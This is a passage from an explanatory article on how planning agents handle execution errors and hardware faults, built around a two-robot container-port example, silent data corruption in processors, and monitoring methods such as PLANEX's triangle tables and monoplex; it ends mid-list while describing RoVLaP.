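# Execution errors and hardware faults in agents that assume their actions always work

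## What perfect action prediction assumes

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with deciding what to do before acting. A planner is a program that takes a description of the current situation, a goal and a set of possible actions, and searches for actions that lead from the situation to the goal. It is usually part of a larger system, called the actor, which also carries out the actions. An actor may be a warehouse robot or software that books flights.

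Since around 1970, much of the field has relied on the simplifying assumption that each action has exactly one result, which the planner can calculate in advance. An execution error occurs when the actor carries out an action and the predicted state does not come about, as when a gripper closes on a box and the box slips out. A hardware fault is a defect in the actor's body, sensors or computer that changes what its actions do or whether it can perform them. For example, if a robot's drive motor burns out, the robot can no longer move. A planner that relies on the simplifying assumption cannot represent either event because of how it represents actions.

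### A port with two robots

Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2024), in *Acting, Planning, and Learning*, a graduate textbook, use a toy container port small enough to work through by hand. It has two locations, loc1 and loc2, two robots, r1 and r2, and two containers, c1 and c2. A *state* is a description of this port at one moment, and it consists entirely of variables with values. For each robot r, loc(r) is the place where it stands, and loaded(r) is true or false according to whether it carries anything. For each container c, pos(c) is either a location or the robot that holds it. In the starting state, s₀, robot r1 and container c1 are at loc1, and r2 stands at loc2 with c2 on board:

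s₀ = {loc(r1) = loc1, loc(r2) = loc2, pos(c1) = loc1, pos(c2) = r2, loaded(r1) = false, loaded(r2) = true}

The *goal* is a condition that the final state must meet, here pos(c1) = loc2. It doesn't restrict where the robots finish or what happens to c2.

The actor has three kinds of *action*. A *precondition* is something that must hold before an action can start. An *effect*, written with an arrow, is a new value that an action gives to a variable.

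| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| take(r, c, l): robot r picks up container c at location l | loc(r) = l, pos(c) = l, loaded(r) = false | pos(c) ← r, loaded(r) ← true |
| move(r, l, m): robot r drives from l to m | loc(r) = l | loc(r) ← m |
| put(r, c, l): robot r sets down container c at l | loc(r) = l, pos(c) = r | pos(c) ← l, loaded(r) ← false |

A rule, written γ(s, a), ties these together by giving the state that follows when the actor performs action a in state s. Ghallab, Nau and Traverso call it the *prediction function* in their earlier textbook, *Automated Planning and Acting* (2016). If s meets all of a's preconditions, γ(s, a) is s with the effects of a applied and every other variable unchanged. Otherwise, γ(s, a) is undefined and a is inapplicable in s. For instance, robot r2 cannot take c1 in s₀ because r2 is in the wrong place and already has a load.

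Modellers write γ as preconditions and effects because a lookup table quickly becomes too large. Even this port's six variables allow 256 combinations of values, though only 56 are physically possible (in some of the others, one robot holds both containers). A larger port in the 2016 textbook, with three docks, three containers and three piles to stack them in, allows 1,019,215,872 combinations, of which fewer than 750 are physically possible.

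A *plan* is a finite list of actions. It solves the problem if each action is applicable in the state γ gives after the preceding actions, and if the final state meets the goal. Getting c1 to loc2 takes three steps: take(r1, c1, loc1), move(r1, loc1, loc2), and then put(r1, c1, loc2). The table shows the three variables that change; r2 stays at loc2, carrying c2.

| State | loc(r1) | pos(c1) | loaded(r1) |
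|---|---|---|---|
| s₀, the start | loc1 | loc1 | false |
| s₁ = γ(s₀, take(r1, c1, loc1)) | loc1 | r1 | true |
| s₂ = γ(s₁, move(r1, loc1, loc2)) | loc2 | r1 | true |
| s₃ = γ(s₂, put(r1, c1, loc2)) | loc2 | loc2 | false |

No shorter plan exists, since a container changes position only through take and put, and the robot has to drive in between.

In s₂, after the drive, c1 is still on r1 because of the clause that leaves unchanged every variable not mentioned in move's effects. This convention goes back to STRIPS, a problem solver for robots at the Stanford Research Institute. An earlier system by Cordell Green needed special axioms for the facts that an action did not disturb, such as objects staying put when the robot drives off. To avoid these axioms, Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, named only the facts that an action changes and assumed that the rest remain valid. This saves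 a lot of writing and search. It also means that a large share of γ's predictions are that an action has no side effects, for example that a container stays on a moving robot, and nobody has examined those predictions one by one.

Every state below s₀ in the table is a *predicted state*, which the planner computes while r1 is still parked. The actor gets an *observed state* by reducing its sensor readings to the same six variables. Ghallab and colleagues describe planning as a search over predicted states and acting as a continual assessment of the observed state. Their simplest procedure for running a plan reads the observed state before each action and stops with a failure if the action is inapplicable in that state. This check would be unnecessary if predictions were perfect.

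### The classical planning assumptions

Predicted and observed states match every time only if the world meets several conditions. The 2016 textbook by Ghallab and colleagues lists three of them as the classical planning assumptions.

Perfect action prediction assumes *a finite, static world*. It has finitely many states and actions, and its state changes only when the actor does something. This rules out other agents and exogenous events (changes the actor did not cause). If both robots stand idle overnight, the port is the same in the morning, and no dock worker has carted c1 away.

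The model assumes *no explicit time and no concurrency*. A history is a sequence s₀, a₁, s₁, a₂, s₂, … that alternates between states and actions. It has no start times, durations or overlapping actions, so r1 and r2 cannot drive at the same time. When r1 drives from loc1 to loc2, the value of loc(r1) changes in a single step. No state places r1 partway along the road, so the model cannot represent the robot getting stuck there.

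*Determinism* means that the state and the action together fix the result, so the actor can predict it with certainty. "This excludes the possibility of accidents or execution errors," the authors write, as well as actions that are random by nature, such as rolling dice. The assumption is easy to miss because it is built into the notation, where γ is a function and so returns only one value. A designer who wants take(r1, c1, loc1) to sometimes leave c1 on the ground instead of putting it on the robot has to replace γ with something that returns several states, perhaps with a probability for each.

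A deterministic model can use preconditions to represent when an action is impossible, so a planner will never send a robot that is already carrying a container to take a second one. The model does not represent cases where the actor performs a possible action and gets a different result from the one predicted.

Textbooks disagree on how many assumptions to count. *Automated Planning*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh, numbers them separately, starting with finiteness, full observability and determinism. Full observability means that the actor always knows the current state, and Ghallab and colleagues added it as a fourth item in their 2024 list. It adds less to the other three than it may seem to because, as they note, an actor that knows the starting state and remembers every action it has performed can infer the current state without observing it. This is dead reckoning,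 so a single misfired action makes the actor's record of the port wrong, and further calculation with γ will not correct it.

### A proof before the robot moves

Because each action has a single result, the robot has nothing to decide while it works, and its plan can be a list of actions without branches. If every action had two possible results, the three-step plan could unfold in as many as eight ways, and a twenty-step plan in more than a million. To be fully prepared, a planner would need a response for each one that could actually occur.

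A plain list of actions can also come with a proof that it works. In s₀, r1 and c1 are both at loc1 and r1 is empty, so take is applicable. In s₁, r1 is at loc1, so move is applicable. In s₂, r1 is at loc2 and holds c1, so put is applicable. In s₃, pos(c1) = loc2, which is the goal. The proof is complete before r1 has moved. The original STRIPS program (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) used a theorem prover. It represented each "world model" as a collection of logical formulas and looked for a sequence of operators (the paper's word for the planner's actions) leading to a model in which the prover could derive the goal.

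Checking a plan takes one pass through its actions, but finding one can be far harder. When the modeller writes out every action individually, as in take(r1, c1, loc1), deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete, and no known method for such problems is fast in the worst case. But the number of states is finite, so a breadth-first search that never expands the same state twice must eventually find a shortest plan or prove that no plan exists. Like the check of a plan, this proof holds only for the actions and states in the model.

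### What the proof leaves unproved

The proof above uses only s₀ and the three action descriptions. Ghallab and colleagues acknowledge that a plan would be certain to produce its predicted final state if the model of the environment were perfect, but that a perfect model is very unlikely. They use imperfect models anyway because rare and mild errors may be acceptable.

The 2016 textbook makes the missing condition precise with the notion of an *interpretation*, which matches each state in the model with a real situation and each action with a real activity. Whenever action a is applicable in state s, performing the matching activity in a situation that corresponds to s must produce a situation that corresponds to γ(s, a). If an interpretation meets this requirement, the four-line proof applies to the actual port. Calculating with γ cannot show that the requirement is met, because it is a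 claim about motors, grippers and floors that has to be checked in the physical world. Ghallab and colleagues concede that meeting the requirements completely is not always feasible in practice.

Proofs about computer systems that act in the world have the same gap between model and reality. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) opens with the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland, which indicated a large Soviet missile attack on 5 October 1960 because the risen moon was reflecting its radar signals back to earth. Smith sees no reason to think that a proof of the program's correctness would have helped. Such a proof shows that a program agrees with its specification, but programmers write both in terms of the same model of the world, and the designers at Thule had not allowed for the moon in theirs. Smith therefore prefers the term "relative consistency" to "correctness".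 Simulation has the same limit on this account, since a simulator also runs on a model. Smith grants that attempting a proof is useful because it forces people to state their assumptions. The same is true of planning, where anyone can inspect the preconditions and effects of take, move and put.

A long run of accurate predictions is evidence that a model fits, and for most machines it is the evidence people rely on, but it is not proof. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, describes theoretical physics since Newton as proving theorems about mathematical models, which physicists then use to make testable predictions. Paulson adds that however accurate the model is today, things could go wrong tomorrow. This is a practical problem for robots, because grippers wear out.

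Planning adds another difficulty because its actions are deliberately coarse. Nilsson and Fikes distinguished the operator, which the planner applies to a world model, from the routine, which makes the robot move. In the 2024 textbook, opening a door is a single action whose effect is that the door is open, and the proof assumes that this action works. To carry it out, the robot runs a routine in which it identifies the type of door, moves close to the knob, grasps it, turns it, pulls, backs away and lets go, monitoring as it does so.

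The state variables cannot represent some failures. If c1 falls off and lands on the road between the two locations, pos(c1) cannot record this, because its only possible values are loc1, loc2, r1 and r2. No variable describes the robots' wheels either. Ghallab and colleagues deliberately leave the wheels out of their 2016 port because none of their examples there requires reasoning about them. So r1 with sound wheels and r1 with a seized axle are the same state, s₁, and in the predicted state γ(s₁, move(r1, loc1, loc2)) the robot is at loc2.

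## How execution departs from the prediction

The three-step plan for the port predicts that container c1 ends up at loc2. If it doesn't, an action may have failed by chance, r1 may be broken, or the plan may include an action whose result always varies. Someone else may also have interfered, or c1 may never have been where the planner assumed it was. An actor that confuses these causes will retry when r1 needs repair, or request a repair when a retry would have been enough.

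### Five sources of mismatch

An *accident* is an unlucky result of an action that the actor was able to perform. For example, robot r1's gripper works and container c1 is in the right place, but c1 slips out as the gripper closes. The same gripper would probably hold it next time.

A *hardware fault*, unlike an accident, lasts until someone repairs it. If robot r1's axle seizes, r1 stays where it is every time it tries to move. A sensor or computer fault may corrupt the robot's record of its movements without affecting the movements themselves.

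In their tutorial slides *Probabilistic Temporal Planning*, Mausam, Smith and Thiébaux list both execution errors and hardware faults for a planetary rover. The rover can lose track of its target or misplace an instrument while all its parts are working, and its hardware can also fail. They also list wheel slippage and obstacle avoidance, which use up time and energy. In a model without time or energy, a late arrival would match the predicted state, even if the time window for the rover's observation had closed.

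Some actions have a *result that varies by nature*. Ghallab and colleagues distinguish these from accidents by whether there is a "nominal case", a result to expect when nothing fails. The throw of a die has none, and neither does a customer's choice between cash and card. They also put sensing in this group. In one of their port examples, a robot looks at a container and gets one of four colour readings. If it gets the third reading, the container is red with a probability of 85%, so a robot that treats it as red will be wrong about one time in seven even though nothing has failed.

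An *exogenous event*, such as a dock worker carting c1 away, can happen while r1 is on the road, and even minor events add up. In another of the textbook's port examples, each of four locations switches between busy and free with probability p during any action. A drive has exactly its predicted result only if none of the four switches, which has probability (1 − p)⁴, or about 81% when p = 0.05. With these events, a drive has 2⁴ = 16 possible results instead of one.

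The last source is a *wrong belief about the starting state*. Every action works as described and nobody interferes, but the yard's records are out of date and c1 was never at loc1, so the proof that the plan works is valid but rests on a false premise.

### Hard cases

Suppose that r1's gripper slips one time in fifty. If a modeller writes γ(s₀, take(r1, c1, loc1)) = s₁, every slip is an accident that the model leaves out. If the modeller instead gives s₁ a probability of 0.98 and s₀ a probability of 0.02, a slip is one of two listed results of a nondeterministic action, although the gripper and the container are the same. Ghallab and colleagues describe choosing between these models as a "design choice" for actions that have a nominal case. *Deliberation with Nondeterministic Domain Models*, Nau's (2022) lecture slides for the same textbook, gives "unintended outcomes" as one of three reasons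 to list several results for an action, along with exogenous events and inherent uncertainty. A model with a longer list can still leave out accidents, just as a model with all six faces of a die omits a throw that rolls off the board.

It is hard to tell an accident from a hardware fault in a single attempt. A gripper might slip one time in fifty with new pads and one time in five with worn ones. The slips look the same, so the wear shows only in the slip rate over many attempts or in a comparison with r2. If new pads bring the rate back to one in fifty, the worn pads caused nine of every ten earlier slips.

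Models often represent exogenous events as variable results of an action. In the textbook's harbour example, the action *park* puts an item in one of two parking areas or, if neither has room, in a transit area. The uncertainty comes from other crews parking their own cargo, but the model lists the three areas as possible results of *park*. The textbook justifies this with a general rule that it is sometimes useful to treat a result as nondeterministic if it depends on something the actor doesn't know. People already treat random number generators this way, although many are deterministic. Similarly, a film of oil that r1 cannot see may fully determine whether c1 slips, but a model that omits the oil can treat the slip as random.

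Whether a change is an exogenous event or causes a wrong belief about the starting state depends on whether it happens after or before the actor reads that state. If the actor reads the state of the yard at 5:55 and a worker moves c1 at 6:00, the move is an exogenous event. If the actor instead reads an outdated list at 6:05, it starts with a wrong belief about where c1 is. Planners can also model this second case as a nondeterministic action by adding an artificial initial state with a single action, whose possible results are all the starting states the actor considers possible. This covers only the starting states that somebody thought to include.

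A nondeterministic γ can represent all five sources because it only lists possible results. The causes still matter in practice. Ghallab and colleagues consider observations and exogenous events the most important sources to model, and leave very rare component failures to separate methods of diagnosis and recovery. They also say that a classic benchmark, in which a robot moving through a grid sometimes lands in the wrong cell, is often unrealistic because a real robot keeps correcting its course as it drives.

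### What recovery depends on

Three properties of a failure limit what the actor can do about it, whatever its source. A failure is *transient* if its cause is gone by the next attempt, and *persistent* otherwise. It is *signalled* if an error message or sensor reading reveals it, and *silent* if the actor must check the result to discover it. It is *reversible* if the actor can return the containers to where they were, and *irreversible* otherwise.

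| Failure | Source | Cause | Signal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1 slips from the gripper at loc1, and r1's load sensor reads "empty" | Accident | Transient | Signalled | Reversible |
| r1's axle seizes at loc1, and the motor controller raises an overload error | Hardware fault | Persistent | Signalled | Reversible (no container has moved) |
| r1's position sensor has drifted, and r1 sets c1 down ten metres short of loc2 | Hardware fault | Persistent | Silent | Reversible |
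| r1's camera misreads a label in the rain, and r1 delivers the wrong container | Result that varies by nature | Transient | Silent | Reversible |
| A truck hits r1, c1 falls into the harbour, and the load sensor reads "empty" | Exogenous event | Transient | Signalled | Irreversible |
| The yard's list places c1 at loc1, but c1 left by ship last night | Wrong belief about the start | Persistent | Silent | Irreversible |

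Retrying is a sensible response to the slip at loc1, but it doesn't help with the seized axle. A silent failure is worse than a signalled one because the actor continues as if the action had worked. If the container slips and r1 has no load sensor, r1 drives to loc2 empty, performs the action of setting c1 down, and records the goal as achieved. Irreversible failures are the ones worth preventing, though they don't always make the goal impossible to achieve. For example, r1 can still deliver c1 if c2 falls into the harbour.

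Practical classifications sometimes mix these properties. Meta (2025) sorts hardware faults in its data centres into static, transient and silent. A static fault is a device that doesn't power on, a transient one may be a crash that occurs only under heat or load, and a silent one is a wrong calculation that leaves no trace. The first two categories describe how consistently a fault occurs, while the third describes whether anything reports it, so a fault can be both silent and persistent.

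A persistent fault can also look transient, so a successful second attempt is weak evidence that the cause has gone. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from ByteDance, where engineers training a large language model started ten runs on the same cluster from the same saved copy of the model. In the first two runs, the loss (the measure of the model's error) jumped. Runs 3 and 4 were normal, but runs 5, 6, 8 and 9 failed at different points from the first two. The engineers then took the affected machines offline to look for a defective processor.

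### How small error rates add up

If each of n steps succeeds independently with probability p, the whole plan runs without a failure with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.99, a 20-step plan runs without a failure about 82% of the time and a 100-step plan about 37%. For a 100-step plan to do so 95% of the time, each step can fail only about once in 1,950 attempts. The gripper that slips one time in fifty will pick up twenty containers in a row without a slip only about 67% of the time.

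These are the probabilities that no step fails. An actor that can recover from failures is more likely to complete the plan. If it notices every failure and can retry each step once, with the same 99% chance of success, a step fails only when both attempts fail, which happens one time in 10,000. The 100-step plan then succeeds 99% of the time.

Both results depend on independence, which means that the chance of success at one step is the same whatever happened at the others. Faults often break this condition because several failures share one cause. Compare two fleets of a hundred robots. In the even fleet, every robot fails at one step in a hundred. In the uneven fleet, ninety robots never fail and ten have a defect that makes them fail at one step in ten. A step succeeds 99% of the time on average in both fleets, but their 100-step plans fare very differently:

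| Fleet | Success without retries | Success with one retry per step |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 37% | 99% |
| Uneven | 90% | 94% |

Without retries, the uneven fleet does much better because its failures are concentrated in ten robots that rarely finish a plan. More generally, if each robot has its own fixed failure rate q, the share of clean runs is the average of (1 − q)ⁿ across the fleet. This function is convex in q, so its average is never below the value that the independent calculation gives for a robot with the average failure rate.

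When robots retry failed actions, the uneven fleet becomes the less reliable one. Its failures always happen on defective robots, so a second attempt by the same robot is ten times as likely to fail as in the even fleet. Correlated failures also make backups less reliable. If r1 and r2 each break down on one day in a hundred, both would be out of action on one day in 10,000 if their failures were independent, but a faulty software update could stop both at once.

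Wear can also push the share of clean runs below the independent figure. If the failure rate climbs steadily from 1% to 3% over a hundred steps, only about 13% of runs are clean. A test of the first few steps would not reveal the increase.

### Processors that return wrong results

Computer processors have well-documented faults that are silent, persistent and concentrated in a few units. Most software assumes that processors are *fail-stop*, meaning that they either compute correctly or stop. *Cores that don't count*, by Govindaraju and colleagues at Google (2021), calls this a fiction. They had observed wrong calculations by cores, the parts of a processor that execute instructions, after the processors had passed their manufacturing tests. *Issue #273* of the newsletter SRE Weekly quotes the paper's estimate of "a few mercurial cores per several thousand machines". It also quotes a case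 in which one core encrypted data wrongly but decrypted its own output perfectly, while decryption elsewhere produced gibberish, so the core would have passed a check of its own work.

Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) traces a hardware fault to a single processor core. The core always returned 0 for the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³, which is 156, though it computed 1.1⁵² correctly. Missing rows in a database revealed the error.

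The most detailed rates come from Google. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, estimate that about 1,000 chips per million silently return wrong results because of defects that manufacturing tests missed. The figure ranges from 318 to 1,857 across eleven computing platforms and did not improve materially over four generations of hardware. They regard these numbers as a lower bound because their own tests miss some defects. Meta has also seen a rate of about one device in a thousand, compared with one in a million for the random bit flips that engineers used to worry about.

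Google's engineers also measured how often defective chips err. Processors known to be defective produced a median of 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every seven weeks. Defective machine-learning chips running real training jobs had a similar rate. Only about one chip in a thousand has the defect, so the average across all chips is one error per chip in roughly 140 years. Mitra and colleagues call these errors "recidivist" because they recur on the same few chips.

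The newest field study, *SDCs in the Wild* by Zheng and colleagues, examines 23 defective GPUs, the processors that do most of the arithmetic in AI training. When engineers replayed the work that had exposed a fault, some GPUs failed every time and others as rarely as once in a hundred million replays. Errors depended strongly on the type of calculation and the input values. Temperatures, clock speeds and memory-error counts all looked normal, and the usual synthetic tests missed more than 60% of defective devices. The study includes only GPUs whose faults were detected, so the faults hardest to find are probably underrepresented. It also does not report what share of all ByteDance's GPUs are defective.

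The two companies' engineers disagree about the cause. Mitra and colleagues blame manufacturing defects, some of which show up only after the chip has been in use for a while, and do not think aging is the cause. Zheng and colleagues blame cumulative wear. Only 25% of their cases surfaced in tests before deployment, while 40% appeared after about a year, and an affected GPU's error rate typically rose over time. On either account, a chip that passes every test when new may start to miscalculate later.

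Errors within a chip are also correlated. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports on more than three million simulator hours of fault injection into a model of a GPU's circuits. Most of the resulting bit-flip errors changed several bits of a number at once, and they recurred at regular intervals across the threads that a GPU runs together. When Meta introduced AMD GPUs, silent corruption was one of three new failure modes that engineers had to resolve, according to *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026). Resolving them more than halved the rate of training failures from its peak, but the paper does not give the share due to silent corruption.

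On these figures, a robot with one processor has about a one in a thousand chance of having a bad chip. If r1 has one, the error can occur anywhere in its reasoning. It may corrupt γ, making the plan wrong from the start. It may also corrupt the step that turns sensor readings into an observed state, so that r1 records container c1 as being at loc2 when it is lying on the road.

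## Noticing that an action has failed

An actor can retry an action, make a new plan or ask for a repair only if it knows that something has gone wrong. An actor that takes the predicted state γ(s, a) as its new state after each action, without checking, never finds out. If container c1 slips from robot r1's gripper at loc1, the actor still records its final state as s₃, where the goal holds, and every later plan that involves c1 starts from a false state.

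*Execution monitoring* means comparing what the actor observes as it works with what the plan predicts or needs. A prediction can fail without affecting anything the plan needs. For example, if a dock worker removes container c2, the observed state no longer matches the prediction, but robot r1 can still deliver container c1. An actor that stopped at every mismatch would often stop unnecessarily, so much of the research on monitoring is about which mismatches an actor can safely ignore.

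### PLANEX and the triangle table

PLANEX, an early monitoring program, carried out the plans that STRIPS made for Shakey, the Stanford Research Institute's wheeled robot. In *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, Fikes (1971) wanted PLANEX to detect when a step had not had its intended result, so that the robot could repeat the step or call for a new plan. He also wanted it to skip steps that had become unnecessary.

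Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, considered making a new plan after every action. This would have removed most of the problem, but they rejected it because it required too much computation. Their timings support this, since STRIPS took more than twelve minutes to find one seven-action plan. PLANEX therefore needed a quicker way to decide whether the rest of the existing plan would still work.

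John Munson prompted them to try a table, and the result was the *triangle table*. Each row lists the facts that one action needs, or in the last row the facts that the goal needs. Each column shows where those facts come from, which is either the starting state or an earlier action. An action cannot supply a fact to a step that comes before it, so the upper right of the table stays empty. The plan for delivering c1 gives this table:

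| Needed by | From the start | From take | From move | From put |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| take | loc(r1) = loc1, pos(c1) = loc1, loaded(r1) = false | | | |
| move | loc(r1) = loc1 | none | | |
| put | none | pos(c1) = r1 | loc(r1) = loc2 | |
| goal | none | none | none | pos(c1) = loc2 |

To find what the plan needs from a given action onward, read that action's row and all the rows below it, but only the columns to the left of the action's own. For move, this block covers the rows for move, put and the goal, and the columns for the start and take. It contains loc(r1) = loc1 and pos(c1) = r1. Columns further right don't matter because the remaining actions will bring about those facts themselves. Fikes and colleagues call such a block a *kernel*. The container plan has four:

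| Remaining plan | Kernel |
|---|---|
| nothing | pos(c1) = loc2 |
| put | loc(r1) = loc2, pos(c1) = r1 |
| move, put | loc(r1) = loc1, pos(c1) = r1 |
| take, move, put | loc(r1) = loc1, pos(c1) = loc1, loaded(r1) = false |

Before every action, PLANEX tests the kernels in this list from the top down and stops at the first that holds. It then carries out the first action of the matching plan. If c1 slips at loc1, only the last kernel holds, so r1 takes c1 again. If a dock worker has already lifted c1 onto r1, r1 skips take and drives off. If c1 is already at loc2, r1 does nothing. If c1 falls off at loc1 just as r1 leaves, r1 reaches loc2 without it and no kernel holds, so PLANEX calls STRIPS for a new plan.

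In a longer, hypothetical run that Fikes anticipated, the robot has to push three boxes together using a map that contains three mistakes. On the way to the first box, the robot bumps into a box that is missing from the map, backs off, photographs it and adds it to the map. It sets out again and finds nothing where the first box should be. Another picture shows that the first box is already next to the second, so PLANEX skips the push that would have brought them together. The robot then finds that the door leading to the third box is closed. No kernel holds any more, so STRIPS plans a route through another room.

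The 1972 version of PLANEX also leaves open any detail the goal doesn't fix. The goal in the port names c1 and loc2 but not r1, so any empty robot standing next to c1 would satisfy the kernel for the full plan. In *Triangle Tables*, Nilsson (1985) later proposed an expanded form of the table as a general programming language for robots.

PLANEX tests its kernels against the robot's model of the world, so it depends on something else to keep that model accurate. In Fikes's scenario, the programs that move the robot make every correction, when they detect a bump, a missing box or a closed door. If r1's gripper closes without grasping c1 and nothing corrects the model, the kernel for "move, put" holds in the model and r1 leaves without c1.

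A hardware fault can also leave a kernel true. If r1's axle seizes after it picks up c1, the port stays in s₁ and move remains the right next action. PLANEX will keep issuing the move command because the published procedure does not count attempts. Identifying the seized axle requires a separate diagnosis.

### The next action and the whole plan

The simplest procedure in Ghallab and colleagues' textbook checks only the preconditions of the next action. If c1 slips at loc1, this check passes because move needs only loc(r1) = loc1. Robot r1 then drives to loc2 empty, and the actor notices the slip only there, when the check fails because put needs pos(c1) = r1. The procedure also can't detect a failure of the plan's last action. If c1 jams in the gripper during put, there is no next action whose preconditions it can check.

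Checking the kernel of the whole remaining plan catches both problems sooner. The kernel for "move, put" includes pos(c1) = r1 even though move doesn't need it, so the actor notices the slip while r1 is still beside the container. After put, checking the kernel for the goal reveals the jam.

An actor can compute these conditions without a triangle table by working backward from the goal, a method called *regression*. To step back over an action, it removes the facts that the action brings about and adds the action's preconditions. If the action would destroy a fact that is still needed, the plan cannot work. In the port, the goal is pos(c1) = loc2. Stepping back over put removes this fact and adds loc(r1) = loc2 and pos(c1) = r1. Stepping back over move replaces loc(r1) = loc2 with loc(r1) = loc1 and keeps pos(c1) = r1, which gives the third kernel in the list.

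In *Monitoring Plan Optimality During Execution* (2007), Fritz and McIlraith pointed out that PLANEX and several later systems had used regression implicitly, as part of particular planning methods. Regression can be separated from those methods and used with plans from any planner. They also proved that a monitor based on regression continues execution exactly when some remaining part of the plan would still reach the goal. Like the proof of the plan itself, this result holds only if the action descriptions are correct.

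A monitor that follows a single list of actions can still abandon the plan too early. Suppose the goal is to have both containers at loc2, and the list starts with put(r2, c2, loc2), followed by r1's three actions. After r1 has delivered c1, a worker loads c2 back onto r2. Repeating put(r2, c2, loc2) would achieve the goal, but that action comes first in the list, and running the list from there also requires c1 to be at loc1. None of the monitor's conditions holds, so the actor replans.

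Muise, McIlraith and Beck, in *Monitoring the Execution of Partial-Order Plans via Regression*, avoid this by storing only which actions must come before which. They compute the conditions for the end of every permitted order. One such order ends with put(r2, c2, loc2), so r2 sets c2 down again. On problems from five domains of the International Planning Competition, their monitor could continue in up to 2.5 times as many states as one that followed a single list, though some of the states they counted can never occur. They also compiled the conditions into a decision diagram, which made checking 2 to 17 times faster even for a single list. The method has trouble with plans that put few constraints on the order, because k actions in no fixed order produce 2ᵏ − 1 conditions, which they found unwieldy above about 15 actions.

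### Whether the plan is still the best one

A plan can still reach the goal after it has stopped being the best way to get there. Fritz and McIlraith use the example of a buyer who drives to a market, buys the goods that a depot has ordered and drives back. Suppose the round trip to Market 1 costs 10 and each item there costs 5, while the trip to Market 2 costs 30 and each item costs 3. For an order of 5 items, Market 1 is cheaper, at 35 against 45. If the order rises to 12 items before the buyer leaves, Market 2 becomes cheaper, at 66 against 70. The buyer can still get everything at Market 1, so every condition for the original plan's success holds, and only a check on cost will show that it is no longer the best plan.

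Fritz and McIlraith's monitor, monoplex, makes this check with information left over from the original search. Their planner uses A*, a search method that ranks each partial plan by its cost so far plus an optimistic estimate of the cost still to come. When A* finds the best plan, it still has unfinished alternatives. For each one, monoplex stores a formula that computes its rank from the current state, much like 30 + 3q. It also stores the alternatives that the planner ruled out as impossible, in case they become possible.

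When the observed state differs from the predicted one, monoplex recalculates only the formulas that mention a changed variable. For example, if the price changes at a market that none of the formulas mention, nothing is recalculated. If no feasible alternative now ranks ahead of the current plan, the plan is provably still optimal and the actor continues with it. Otherwise, monoplex triggers replanning.

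The motivation came from RoboCup, where teams of robots play soccer. The robots typically observe the game ten times a second and must decide each time whether to carry on. The experiments, however, used simulated failures in two standard planning domains. Fritz and McIlraith took nine problems in which an agent buys goods at several markets, found an optimal plan for each, and then changed the state of the world. They either multiplied a number, such as a price, by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5, or switched a fact between true and false. For each of the resulting 2,574 cases, they timed both monoplex and a search from scratch.

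| Result | Cases |
|---|---|
| Monoplex confirmed that the plan was still optimal | 1,785 |
| The plan no longer worked | 105 |
| Monoplex raised an alarm about cost, and a better plan existed | 344 |
| Monoplex raised an alarm about cost, but the plan was still optimal | 340 |

Monoplex was on average 209 times faster than replanning, and it was slower in only 8 cases. Most changes affected very little of the stored information. Only 1.18% of the preconditions that a new search evaluated needed re-evaluating, and in 545 cases monoplex didn't need to re-evaluate any states or preconditions. On two problems from a second domain, where actions have durations, the average speed-up was 140 times.

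These speed-ups are for the check alone. The actor still has to replan after an alarm, and monoplex raised 789 alarms, in 31% of the cases. If the timings had included replanning, monoplex would have been slower in far more than 8 cases. If every new search took equally long, an actor with monoplex would do a little under a third as much planning as one that replans after every change. That saving is useful, but much smaller than the 209-fold speed-up for the check.

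About half of the alarms about cost were unnecessary. An alternative's rank includes an optimistic estimate, so the alternative can look better than the current plan but turn out to have a higher cost or be impossible. Only further search can show whether it is better. Fritz and McIlraith doubted that an exact test would be faster than replanning.

### False alarms and missed alarms

Monoplex relies on some other part of the system to supply the actual state. Real sensors can be wrong, and when failures are rare, most of even a good sensor's alarms can be false. Suppose r1's gripper slips one time in fifty, and after each pickup a camera checks whether c1 is on board, with a 5% chance of error either way. In 1,000 pickups, the gripper slips 20 times and the camera catches 19. But it also raises a false alarm after 49 of the 980 successful pickups, so 49 of its 68 alarms, or 72%, are false.

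If r1 reacts only when two independent readings both show c1 missing, the number of false alarms falls from 49 to two or three, but r1 misses about two slips instead of one. Two pictures from the same angle may share the same mistake, in which case the second adds little.

A false alarm may waste a planning run, but a missed alarm can do much more harm. After a missed slip, the port's next plan may have a crane load c1 onto a ship. If the ship sails before anyone notices, the slip becomes irreversible, although one retry would have fixed it earlier.

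What the actor checks also affects how often it raises false alarms. Suppose the state contains 20 facts, and the actor reads each with 99% accuracy and independent errors. If it compares the whole observed state with the whole predicted state, it will stop needlessly at about 18% of steps. The kernel for "move, put" contains only two facts, so checking those alone reduces the rate to about 2%. Monitoring what the plan needs catches failures earlier than checking only the next action, and raises fewer false alarms than checking everything.

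### Monitoring a belief

Some robots get their observed state from a vision-language model, a neural network that answers questions about images. Its answers can change drastically from one picture to the next. The standard comparison of expected and observed states can then lead to constant replanning, according to *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (Azran, Navat and Keren, 2026). The paper's system, RoVLaP, keeps a probability for each fact instead of a true or false value.

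After each action, RoVLaP takes a picture and asks the model a question about each fact, for example whether the cabinet is open. It reads the probabilities the model assigns to "yes", "no" and "unknown". If "unknown" is the most likely answer, RoVLaP keeps its earlier belief about that fact. Otherwise, it rescales the other two probabilities to add up to 1 and combines the result with its earlier belief by adding their log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Starting from 0.5, one reading of 0.9 gives a belief of 0.9, and a second raises it to about 0.99. A contrary reading of 0.1 then lowers it only to 0.9, whereas an agent that relied on only the latest picture would lower it to 0.1.

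RoVLaP uses these beliefs to calculate the probability of whole states. It collects the most likely states until their total probability reaches a user-set threshold θ, then looks for one plan that works from all of them. In one task, the robot has to put a bowl in the sink but cannot see the bowl. RoVLaP's plan opens the cabinet first, which works whether or not the bowl is inside.

RoVLaP replans in three situations:

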